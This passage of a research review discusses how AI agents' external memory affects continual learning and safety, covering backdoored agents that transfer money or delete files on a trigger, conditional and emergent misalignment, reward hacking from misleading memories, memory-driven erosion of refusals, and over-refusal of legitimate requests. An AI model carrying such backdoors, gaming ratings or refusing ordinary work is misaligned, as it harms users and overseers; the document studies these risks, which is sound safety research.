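$$Q(s,c)=\frac{\sum_i k(s,s_i)\,Q_i}{\sum_i k(s,s_i)},\qquad P(c\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'}e^{Q(s,c')/\tau}}$$

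Here $s_i$ and $Q_i$ are the state and value from an earlier use of the case, $k$ measures the similarity of two states, and $\tau$ sets how much the choice varies. Suppose the planner has used a case twice, once in a state very similar to the current one ($k=0.8$) with a value of 0.9, and once in a less similar state ($k=0.2$) with a value of 0.2. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the only other case has an estimate of 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.2, the system picks the first case about 79% of the time. By sometimes choosing the other case, the system can discover whether its estimate for that case was too low.

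Memento keeps its language models frozen but uses gradient descent to train a small network, which computes $k$, on a buffer of past interactions. Further training could therefore overwrite what this network learned earlier, though it has far fewer weights than a language model.

On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require many steps and tools, Memento scored 79.4% on the test set. It scored 87.9% on the validation set, where a question counted as correct if any of three attempts succeeded. On DeepResearcher, a set of web research questions, it reached an F1 score of 66.6%, higher than the best system that had trained its language model. These scores depend heavily on strong commercial models and good tools. Adding cases to the memory improved accuracy by 4.7 to 9.6 points on tasks unlike those the cases came from, which is the best evidence that the memory itself helps.

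Zhou and colleagues warn that most agent memories keep adding cases without selecting among them, until the benefit of the cases no longer justifies the work of searching them. They describe two systems that address this. Mem0 chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing, while MemoryBank lets old entries of little use fade and strengthens facts that matter to the user.

### Lessons in words and in vectors

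MemRL and Memento focus on choosing the right record of a past attempt, while *ReasoningBank* (2025) focuses on what to write, distilling general strategies from both successes and failures. For example, an agent that miscounts a customer's orders might store the lesson to check for more pages before counting. That lesson would help on many websites where the record of the original attempt would not, though a mistaken lesson could do harm just as widely.

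The system combines its memory with test-time scaling, which here means spending extra computation on several attempts at the same task. The agent draws better lessons by comparing varied attempts, then uses those lessons to take later attempts in more promising directions. *ReasoningBank* reports that the memory consistently improved performance and reduced redundant exploration.

Written lessons may not work for every skill. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) found that giving a model its earlier reasoning on other problems hardly helped with difficult mathematics, even after the model had reflected on and refined that reasoning. They instead store each experience as a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the system places before the input. A soft prompt has about 0.001% as many numbers as the model has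 weights.

To create a soft-prompt memory, the model attempts a problem several times and treats its most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, the attempts that gave 12 receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. A few steps of reinforcement learning then adjust the soft prompt while the model stays frozen. This requires no outside feedback, but if the right answer was 15, the adjusted soft prompt makes the wrong answer more likely.

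When a new problem arrives, the system retrieves the closest soft prompt, and the model answers once with it and once without. If the answers differ, a verifier chooses between them, because some soft prompts can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Dorovatas and colleagues report that this significantly outperformed both the model alone and retrieval of written reasoning on competition mathematics, and that soft prompts from one set of problems also helped on others. Training one soft prompt also can't overwrite another.

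### Which memory deserves the credit?

An agent usually finds out whether it succeeded only after taking many steps and retrieving several memories. To learn from the result, it has to work out which of its decisions to store or retrieve a memory affected the outcome. This is a form of the credit-assignment problem in reinforcement learning.

MemRL gives the same reward to every memory in the prompt. If the agent retrieves three entries with values of 0.5 and succeeds, all three rise to 0.65, even if two of them contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using Shapley values, from game theory. A memory's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the agent could have received the memories. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time with no memory, 70% with A, 40% with B, and 80% with both. A adds 30 percentage points if it comes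 first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. B adds nothing if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 5. This divides the credit fairly, but it requires results for every combination of memories. Ten memories have 1,024 combinations, and the agent would have to attempt the task several times with each.

A memory can also get credit for a success that would have happened without it. If an agent solves 90% of routine tasks unaided, a useless memory that it retrieves for them will have a value of about 0.9, while a memory that raises success on a hard task from 10% to 40% will have a value of only 0.4. MemRL reduces this problem by comparing only memories from similar tasks. But because the problem remains, the strong correlation Zhang and colleagues found between Q-values and success (0.86) doesn't show that the highly rated memories caused the successes.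 A reward for finishing the task also doesn't penalize a memory that encouraged an unsafe shortcut, so accumulated experience can make an agent less safe while its scores improve.

If MemRL credits an entry wrongly, the error can last, because MemRL updates an entry's value only when the agent uses that entry. Two unlucky failures lower a good entry's value from its initial 0.5 to about 0.25. The agent may then stop retrieving the entry, which leaves its value wrong.

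Decisions about what to write to memory are even harder to evaluate. A note may not prove useful until months after the agent wrote it, and if the agent chose not to write one, there is no entry to link the failure to when a later task fails. MemRL and Memento avoid this problem by storing something after every attempt, so all selection happens at retrieval.

### Continual learning or more context?

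Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that all such systems merely look things up. They say retrieval generalizes only to cases similar to the stored ones, while learning in the weights produces abstract rules that apply to new inputs. But text can also state an abstract rule, as the lesson about prices in cents does, and a frozen model can apply that rule to a new question if the search finds the rule.

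*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) holds that continual learning requires what is learned to persist. A frozen model reasoning over a temporary context doesn't learn continually, but it can be part of a system that does. This fits Abel and colleagues' definition of an agent, which covers the memory as well as the model. Whether we call the system a continual learner matters less than whether its experience makes the whole system perform better. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that memory systems score close to the maximum on many recall tests, but that it remains unclear whether accurate recall helps agents act.

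*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether an agent improves from its own experience. It has six kinds of task: programming, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying databases, playing strategic games and forecasting sales. Each is a sequence of problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

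As in the comparison with a reset memory, the team subtracts the score that the same system gets when it starts fresh on every problem. It then divides the result by the most the system could have gained:

$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{r_{\text{experience}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

An agent that scores 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has improved by 0.15 of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%. A rising score alone would not show that the agent had learned from experience, because the later problems might be easier. For the same reason, *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that work through a stream of 100 subtasks with agents that do each subtask independently, since the order of the subtasks in each stream depends partly on difficulty.

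The simplest system in *Continual Learning Bench* keeps the full history in the prompt. The others maintain a notepad, extract and retrieve facts (Mem0), keep a playbook of strategies (ACE), or run in a commercial coding program that condenses long histories (Claude Code and Codex).

| Model | Memory | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
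| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

All of these systems improved with experience, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform ACE and mostly outperformed the notepad, but Mem0 matched its gain with GPT-5.4. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points for the full history with GPT-5.4 and 6 for Mem0. Agents often kept mistaken early beliefs despite feedback contradicting them. On the disease task, no system found the hidden structure.

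The team then divided the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when only older experience can help. Plasticity is the gain on the following problems, when the agent can also learn from the new conditions. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well. Full history and Claude Code adapted quickly. GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

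Full history has an advantage in this benchmark because each sequence contains only tens of problems. Over months of work, the history would outgrow any prompt, and the agent would have to select from it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is much broader, with 120 sequences of office work from 89 professional roles, but each sequence has only five levels.

### When experience carries over, and when it interferes

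How useful a memory looks also depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls this with two kinds of task stream. In a compositional stream, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that cleans up dates and later need it in a larger program. A naive stream doesn't guarantee such reuse. The tasks cover programming, web research and language reasoning. New tasks outside the stream then test whether what the agent learned generalizes.

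The memory designs performed similarly in the naive streams, while the compositional streams showed more clearly which designs could learn. In naive streams and on the new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. In a listing of the best *AGENTCL* results on the website Wizwand, the highest accuracy on new tasks was 71.7% after a compositional stream of programming tasks and 70.8% after a naive one. These results may come from different memory designs, but they give little sign that reusable experience within a stream helped much on tasks outside it.

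To study how memory design affects learning, Shu and colleagues built MemProbe, which filters out unreliable experiences before storing interactions, insights and skills. Filtering by reliability can't prevent all harm, because a lesson can be correct for one kind of task and misleading for another.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured this kind of interference on a benchmark where an agent repairs code over 12 rounds and the same task families recur. The agent tests each proposed skill by running code before storing it. With the same skills in memory, retrieving only those from the current task's family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger test with 27 random task orders, separating the families improved performance by 0.063 over a shared memory and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory, so the agent with the shared memory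 did slightly worse than the one without updates.

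## Would external memory make harmful behaviours easier to remove?

When memory entries for one task interfere with another, a developer can separate or delete them without retraining the model. A harmful behaviour would be just as easy to remove if it depended on an entry in memory. For example, an agent might tell a caller where a customer lives because the address is stored in its memory. Once the developer deletes that entry, the agent can't reveal the address. But if someone trained an agent to send private files to a stranger whenever a request mentions a certain city, that tendency would be in the weights, and the developer would have no entry to delete.

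### Deleting harmful information

Wu and colleagues pointed out that a developer can easily clear private or copyrighted material from an external memory, but not from trained weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a similar argument about harmful content. A developer can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but has to change the weights to remove a harmful pattern learned in training, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

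In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built a model around this difference. They trained its 1.3 billion weights only on text with little legal risk, such as old books, court records and freely licensed code. Copyrighted and private text went into a kNN-LM datastore, which the model could search but never trained on. On eight kinds of text that mostly differed from its training data, the model had an average perplexity of 19.0 without a datastore and 12.0 with one. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, reached 11.3, so the datastore closed about 90% of the gap.

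To see what happens when an author withdraws her work, the team tested the model on each of the seven Harry Potter books in turn, with the other six either included in the datastore or left out. The table shows average perplexity over the seven books.

| Model | Datastore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SILO | None | 17.4 |
| SILO | Books, including the other six Harry Potter books | 12.9 |
| SILO | Books, with no Harry Potter | 16.5 |
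| Pythia | None | 10.1 |

Leaving out the six books removed 80% of the benefit of the datastore (3.6 of 4.5 points). The remaining 0.9 points came from books by other authors, which still help a model predict a novel. Pythia, which had no datastore, did best because its training data included the Harry Potter books. If a developer attached a datastore to Pythia and then deleted the books from the datastore, Pythia would still have what it had learned from them in its weights.

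### When deletion is complete

Min and colleagues say that data removed from the datastore can no longer contribute to any prediction. This is true of the deleted entries, but the information in them is fully removed only if the developer can find every entry that contains it, no copy remains in a summary or in the weights, and the model can't reconstruct it from what it already knows.

Finding every relevant entry in an agent's memory can be hard. A customer's address might appear in the original conversation, a delivery log and several later notes. A search that is likely to find any given copy may still miss one, especially a note that describes the house without giving the address. Recording where each entry came from makes this easier, because the developer can then delete everything from one source. SILO's datastore also lets developers trace a prediction to the entries behind it. For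 example, when the model predicted the prison name "Azkaban" in the sixth Harry Potter book, the closest entry came from the fourth.

Many memory systems also make copies in other forms. An agent may summarise a conversation and then draw a general lesson from the summary, so deleting the conversation leaves the summary and the lesson in place. Consolidation copies the memory's contents into the weights, so the developer again has to remove any harmful behaviour from the weights.

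Memories made of vectors have a less visible version of this problem. MemoryLLM processes each new passage together with some of its existing memory vectors, so the new vectors may carry traces of earlier passages. In a Memorizing Transformer, an entry's key and value also reflect the text that came before it. Removing one passage's entries may therefore leave traces of it in later entries. Clearing the whole memory would remove these traces, but a system meant to keep learning would lose everything else it had stored.

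The last condition depends on how the developer trained the model. Min and colleagues kept risky text out of training, but most language models train on a large part of the public web. Deleting a document about a well-known poison from an agent's memory achieves little if the model learned the same chemistry from textbooks. Deletion works best for information that was never in the training data and can't be inferred from anything else in the system, such as a private address or a leaked password.

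### Behaviour trained into the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of harmful backdoors in language models, Hubinger and colleagues gave safety training to models with backdoors and tested whether the misbehaviour survived. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Some of the behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes seemed to teach a model to recognize its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

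Huang and colleagues' own experiments are more encouraging. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to work as an agent with a backdoor. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses and requests in a certain language. The agent almost always took a harmful action, such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting files, when its trigger appeared, and almost never did so without it.

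Someone who downloads such a model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't train against it directly. The team therefore tried an indirect method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears. The team hoped that unlearning the second backdoor would remove the first one too.

In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. About 15% of the originals survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the other 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so an agent that used to delete files might transfer money instead. The unlearning step then removed most of what was left. In 35 of the 40 runs the team scored in detail, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time afterwards.

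The method was less reliable when an attacker had planted two to four backdoors at once. Planting another then erased only about 36% of the original backdoors. If the defender knew one of the original triggers, training against it removed the others in 52 of 60 cases.

Huang and colleagues also examined the layers of an agent that had returned to normal behaviour, using a tool that translates each layer's vectors into the words they make more likely. When the old trigger appeared, words related to it still showed up in the intermediate layers, although the agent no longer acted on them. This is one example, and a trace of the trigger isn't proof that the behaviour could return. But the example does mean that good behaviour after the treatment doesn't show that the weights have lost the association.

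These results come from one fairly small model, and the team could check whether the treatment had worked because it knew the original triggers, which a real defender wouldn't. Huang and colleagues also mention work on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning, which might resist their method better. The successful removals all changed the weights, so a developer who uses external memory and keeps the weights frozen can't use the one method that worked.

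### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Harmful dispositions can also arise without anyone planting them. When researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, it may start to misbehave in unrelated ways, like praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for it in *Conditional misalignment*. All three made the models look safe on the usual questions, but the misbehaviour came back when a question resembled the bad training data.

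The first remedy was to mix the bad data with harmless data. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the data was insecure code and 10% was ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions, but reached 25% when it was told to answer in the form of a Python string.

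The second remedy was to train on harmless data afterwards, as a developer would probably do after discovering the problem. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which it seemed aligned on the standard questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That is about ten of the 2,400 answers from three training runs, compared with about one without the instruction. The later training had removed most of the problem, and the remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

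A rate this low can still matter for a widely used model. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who leads the group behind these experiments, said that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect many people if a billion used the model every month.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a prompt during training that gives the model an innocent reason for the bad examples. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in the same unusual format as those 90 examples. When every training example included the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the trained model called itself Hitler nearly every time the prompt was present and almost never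 without it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. The results differed widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better.

The 90 answers also show why searching for a harmful entry to delete may not remove a disposition. No single answer is harmful. Many people like Wagner, for example. The persona came from the answers as a group and what the model already knew about Hitler.

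### Would freezing or forgetting help?

Freezing the weights preserves bad behaviour along with good. If a trigger made the model transfer money before the memory was added, it will still do so whenever the memory is off. When the memory is on, retrieved text changes the model's input, which could make the behaviour less likely, or more likely if, for example, a retrieved note contains the trigger.

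Freezing the weights is still valuable when they contain good dispositions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns by updating its weights could forget its safety training, because nothing separates the weights responsible for safety from the rest. In its example, a coding assistant learns from its users. If many of those who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose, the assistant may gradually learn to refuse less often. Freezing the weights prevents this change. But a developer who freezes a model after it passes the standard tests may also preserve a behaviour that those tests didn't trigger.

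A developer might instead keep training the model and hope that it forgets the harmful behaviour. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this would work in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on biographies of new people that overlapped only with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered, and only later began a slow and lasting decline. Nothing in the new training data could have taught the model the facts in A again, so they must have survived the collapse.

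The team reproduced this pattern in a small associative memory, where the key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part all keys share, $e_i$ is the part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shared part. Because of the shared part, training on new facts moves the internal vectors of all the old facts in the same direction, towards answers like those of the new facts.

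Suppose a model scores the right answer to an old question at 5, a wrong answer from the same old set at 2, and answers typical of the new facts at 1. If training raises the score of every answer of the new kind by 6, those answers now score 7, so the model gives one of them and seems to have forgotten the old fact. But the right answer still scores higher than the wrong old one, so undoing the increase would make the model give the right answer again.

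In the experiments, training undid the shift on its own. Transformers normalize their internal vectors to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. At first this doesn't hurt the new facts, because the model hasn't yet learned to tell them apart. Once it has, the shift interferes with telling them apart, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep adding up and cause the lasting decline. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

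Palit and colleagues studied facts, and it is an open question whether harmful dispositions behave the same way. Dubiński and colleagues found that benign training hid misbehaviour that a cue could bring back. This looks similar, but nobody has shown that a common shift caused it. If one did, a model could stop misbehaving after further training and start again after still more training, even if the new data were harmless.

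Gradual forgetting during further training might eventually erase a harmful behaviour for good, but it isn't selective. The training that overwrote old facts in O'Neill and colleagues' model also damaged its general abilities, so a developer who relied on forgetting could lose much of the model's usefulness before the harmful behaviour was gone. Better continual learning would make accidental erasure even less likely, because a method such as sparse memory finetuning is designed to preserve old abilities and doesn't distinguish harmful ones from the rest.

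### Corrections stored as memories

Instead of removing a behaviour from the weights, a developer can store a correction that overrides it. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, proposed a system of this kind called SERAC. It keeps a list of corrections in plain text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each correction applies to it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate correction model reads the question together with that correction and answers. Otherwise the question goes to the original model:

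$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}h(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the scope classifier, $h$ is the correction model, and $z^*$ is the correction most likely to apply to question $x$. A good classifier would also apply the correction about the prime minister to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" but not to a question about the French president.

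With ten corrections in memory, SERAC answered 98.6% of the affected questions correctly on a basic test and changed only 0.9% of unrelated answers. It answered 91.3% correctly on a test that also included questions requiring some reasoning about the correction. Most of its errors came from the classifier, which recognized only 85.5% of the harder questions that a correction should have covered. When given the right correction, the correction model answered 98.7% of these questions correctly.

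The separate correction model made a large difference. When the team instead put the retrieved correction in the original model's prompt, success on the harder test fell from 91.3% to 27.8%. The original model was a question-answering model with 770 million weights, and current language models follow instructions in a prompt far better. Still, the result shows that retrieving a correction doesn't guarantee the model will act on it. SERAC avoids this problem by bypassing the original model, which also bypasses any harmful disposition in its weights.

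SERAC's performance hardly declined with up to 75 corrections at once, while two methods that change the weights failed almost completely. Adding corrections one at a time gives the same result as adding them together, since each is a new item on the list. The same trained SERAC system also worked with original models of different sizes. But 75 corrections are few for a model used for years, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the list could grow without limit.

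GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), handles much longer sequences. It stores corrections as keys and values at one layer of the model, and each key has a radius. When an input's internal vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. Otherwise, the layer's output is unchanged. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent trains only the value, for 100 steps, to make the model give the right answer.

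GRACE adjusts the keys' radii as corrections accumulate. Suppose a key has a radius of 1, and a new error appears at a distance of 1.5. A new key with a radius of 1 would overlap the old one. If both errors have the same correct answer, GRACE widens the old radius to 2, so one key covers both. If the correct answers differ, it adds a second key and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between them.

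Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, correcting errors one at a time. T5 answered questions, and BERT sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic. For GPT-2 XL, they took short biographies written by GPT-3 and replaced the false sentences with the corresponding ones from Wikipedia. The scores below are F1 for T5, accuracy for BERT and perplexity for GPT-2 XL. Lower perplexity is better.

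| Model | Corrections | Keys | Original task before | Original task after | Corrected inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 1,000 | 137 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| BERT | 381 | 252 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98 | 15.84 | 7.14 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same errors did much more damage. It lowered T5's score on its original task to 0.56 and raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on web text to 1,449. With GRACE, T5 kept nearly all of its corrections using only one key for every seven. GPT-2 XL needed almost one key per correction, because each false sentence had its own replacement.

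BERT's accuracy on older court documents fell by 18 points even though its weights never changed. The rules for assigning topics had changed over the years, so similar documents could need different labels. Some of the new corrections probably applied to old documents that BERT had been classifying correctly.

### Triggers that no correction covers

These experiments corrected facts, topic labels and false statements, not harmful behaviour that someone had deliberately trained in. The closest case is a test in which SERAC changed the opinions of a small chatbot. The original chatbot said vaccines were dangerous and that it didn't trust them. After Mitchell and colleagues stored the instruction "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive", it said vaccines were great. SERAC changed the chatbot's opinions on the chosen topics almost every time, without affecting its answers on other topics.

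The chatbot's opinion was easy to correct because the developer knew which questions would bring it out. A backdoor or a conditionally misaligned model is harder to correct, because a correction acts only on inputs that the system matches to it. For example, a developer might see an agent misbehave after requests that mention Reykjavik and add a correction about Reykjavik. If requests in formal language also trigger the misbehaviour, that correction won't prevent it when a formal request doesn't mention Reykjavik.

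Suppose 70% of an agent's harmful actions follow a trigger that the developer knows about, and the other 30% follow one that nobody has found. A classifier that recognizes 85.5% of the first kind and none of the second would miss 0.70 × 0.145 + 0.30, or about 40% of the harmful actions. A wider scope would catch more harmful actions but also override more good answers, as GRACE seems to have done with the court documents.

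Better tools for looking inside models might help developers find unknown triggers. Evans's group has worked on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal vectors in words. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, the oracles may be able to detect when a backdoor has been activated, although they sometimes make up explanations. Evans is less optimistic that they can reveal an inactive backdoor or identify its trigger.

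A developer can also check the agent's actions instead of its inputs. For example, software can hold every money transfer until the user confirms it, and the developer doesn't need to know what triggers a harmful transfer. But this only works for harmful actions that the developer has thought of, and it doesn't remove the agent's disposition to take them.

A stored correction is also as easy to delete as any other entry. If the system evicts it to save space, or someone runs the model without the memory, the original behaviour returns. This is a particular problem for models with public weights, since anyone can run them without the corrections.

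Mitchell and colleagues suggest a way to keep the list of corrections short, which would also make the corrections harder to lose. The developer would periodically train a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system, including its corrections, and then empty the memory. But the copy would start with the original weights and learn only from the examples in its training data. If an unknown trigger never appeared in those examples, the training would not directly teach the copy to ignore it.

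## Can the memory itself make harmful behaviour persist?

An agent's memory records the agent's own behaviour and then influences what it does next. A model with frozen weights can therefore become less safe without any retraining or harmful instruction. On task $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$, produces an output $y_t$ and stores the result:

$$y_t=f(x_t;\,W,\,M_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{(x_t,y_t,r_t)\}$$

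The weights $W$ never change, but the memory $M_t$ grows by one entry each time. Here $r_t$ is the feedback the agent received. If a mistake gets good feedback, the agent stores it as a success and may repeat it.

Suppose a customer-service agent adds the three most similar past cases to its prompt, and customers rate each conversation:

1. A customer demands a refund for shoes he has worn for a year. None of the three retrieved cases involves a refund, but the agent gives in. The customer gives it five stars, and the agent stores the case.
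2. A customer complains that her parcel arrived a day late. The search returns the shoe case, because both customers were unhappy. The agent offers a refund she hadn't asked for, gets five stars again and stores that case too.
3. A customer is annoyed that he can't work out how to wash a coat. Two of the three retrieved cases now show a refund followed by a top rating, so the agent offers him a refund before it answers his question.

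If he also gives five stars, all three cases retrieved for the next unhappy customer may be refunds. The ratings look excellent, so the developer has no obvious reason to investigate. With an empty memory, the same model would have explained how to wash the coat. Deleting the shoe case now would achieve little, because the model can still draw the same lesson from two later cases.

An attacker can also plant misleading entries, and Ding and colleagues warn that these can influence an agent long after the attacker has gone.

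### Fewer refusals after ordinary coding work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for harmful changes that result from an agent's self-improvement. Memory misevolution is a decline in an agent's safety caused by the experience it accumulates in memory.

Their main memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed, and spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The team then put the resulting strategies in its prompt and tested it on RedCode-Gen, a collection of requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had a memory and 54.4% afterwards. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests, the agent with memory neither refused nor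 produced what was asked for.

The agent had learned these strategies from ordinary programming, so harmful examples can't explain the change. But the strategies also made the prompt longer, and a long prompt might weaken a model's safety training whatever it contains. This comparison doesn't show whether the change came from the strategies' content or the prompt's length.

A second set of experiments looked for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent memories of past actions and their ratings, then a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong. In one medical case, past users had liked reassurance, and the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose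 the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least.

The team had written those histories to be misleading, so the result shows how agents respond to a bad pattern but not how often one forms. To observe one forming, they ran a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 simulated conversations and tested it with ten requests after every ten conversations. It stayed safe until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This is a single run with simulated customers, but it shows that one incident can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

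In the same paper, updating the weights had similar effects, although the decline was more gradual. Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented became steadily less safe. A round of safety training afterwards raised one of these models' share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. When the weights are frozen, the developer can at least undo the damage by emptying the memory.

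Shao and colleagues also tried a milder remedy, telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. The refusal rate for harmful code rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the earlier drop, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the reward-hacking cases, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Tools that an agent writes for itself are also a kind of memory. In one example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later reused it unchanged on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which could be enough to identify a patient. In 25 tests of this kind of reuse, eight models acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

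### Why harmless experience can make an agent less safe

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that the coding experiment lacked. The agents used ReasoningBank to collect lessons from ordinary web tasks, then were tested on BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for browser agents. The control replaced the lessons with the same length of extra system instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

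| Model | No experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made almost no difference, so the content of the lessons must explain most of the increase. In a simulated household, experience also made harmful requests succeed more often for all five models, with the smallest increase, 2.6 points, for Qwen3-235B. Another memory system, which learns workflows in advance and then stops adding to them, had a similar effect on all seven models the team tested.

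The lessons were harmless in themselves, but nearly all of them described how to complete a task. An agent that reads three such examples is more likely to complete the next task, even when it should refuse. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o less safe. In the household tests, most of the decline in safety came early, and the agents never recovered. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, their safety kept declining.

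Some of the increase reflects a greater ability to carry out harmful requests rather than a greater willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which an agent behaved safely without its memory and unsafely with it. In 5% of GPT-4o's cases on the web and 39% of Claude's in the household, the agent had previously failed only because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the retrieved experience fixed that. An agent that fails at a harmful request only because of such errors was never safe, and anything that made it more competent could have had the same result.

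A memory full of completed tasks may encourage the agent to act, so including refusals might restore some caution. The team tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks. The agent's safety declined further when that experience showed it carrying the tasks out. Including refusals made harmful requests succeed much less often, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse legitimate requests.

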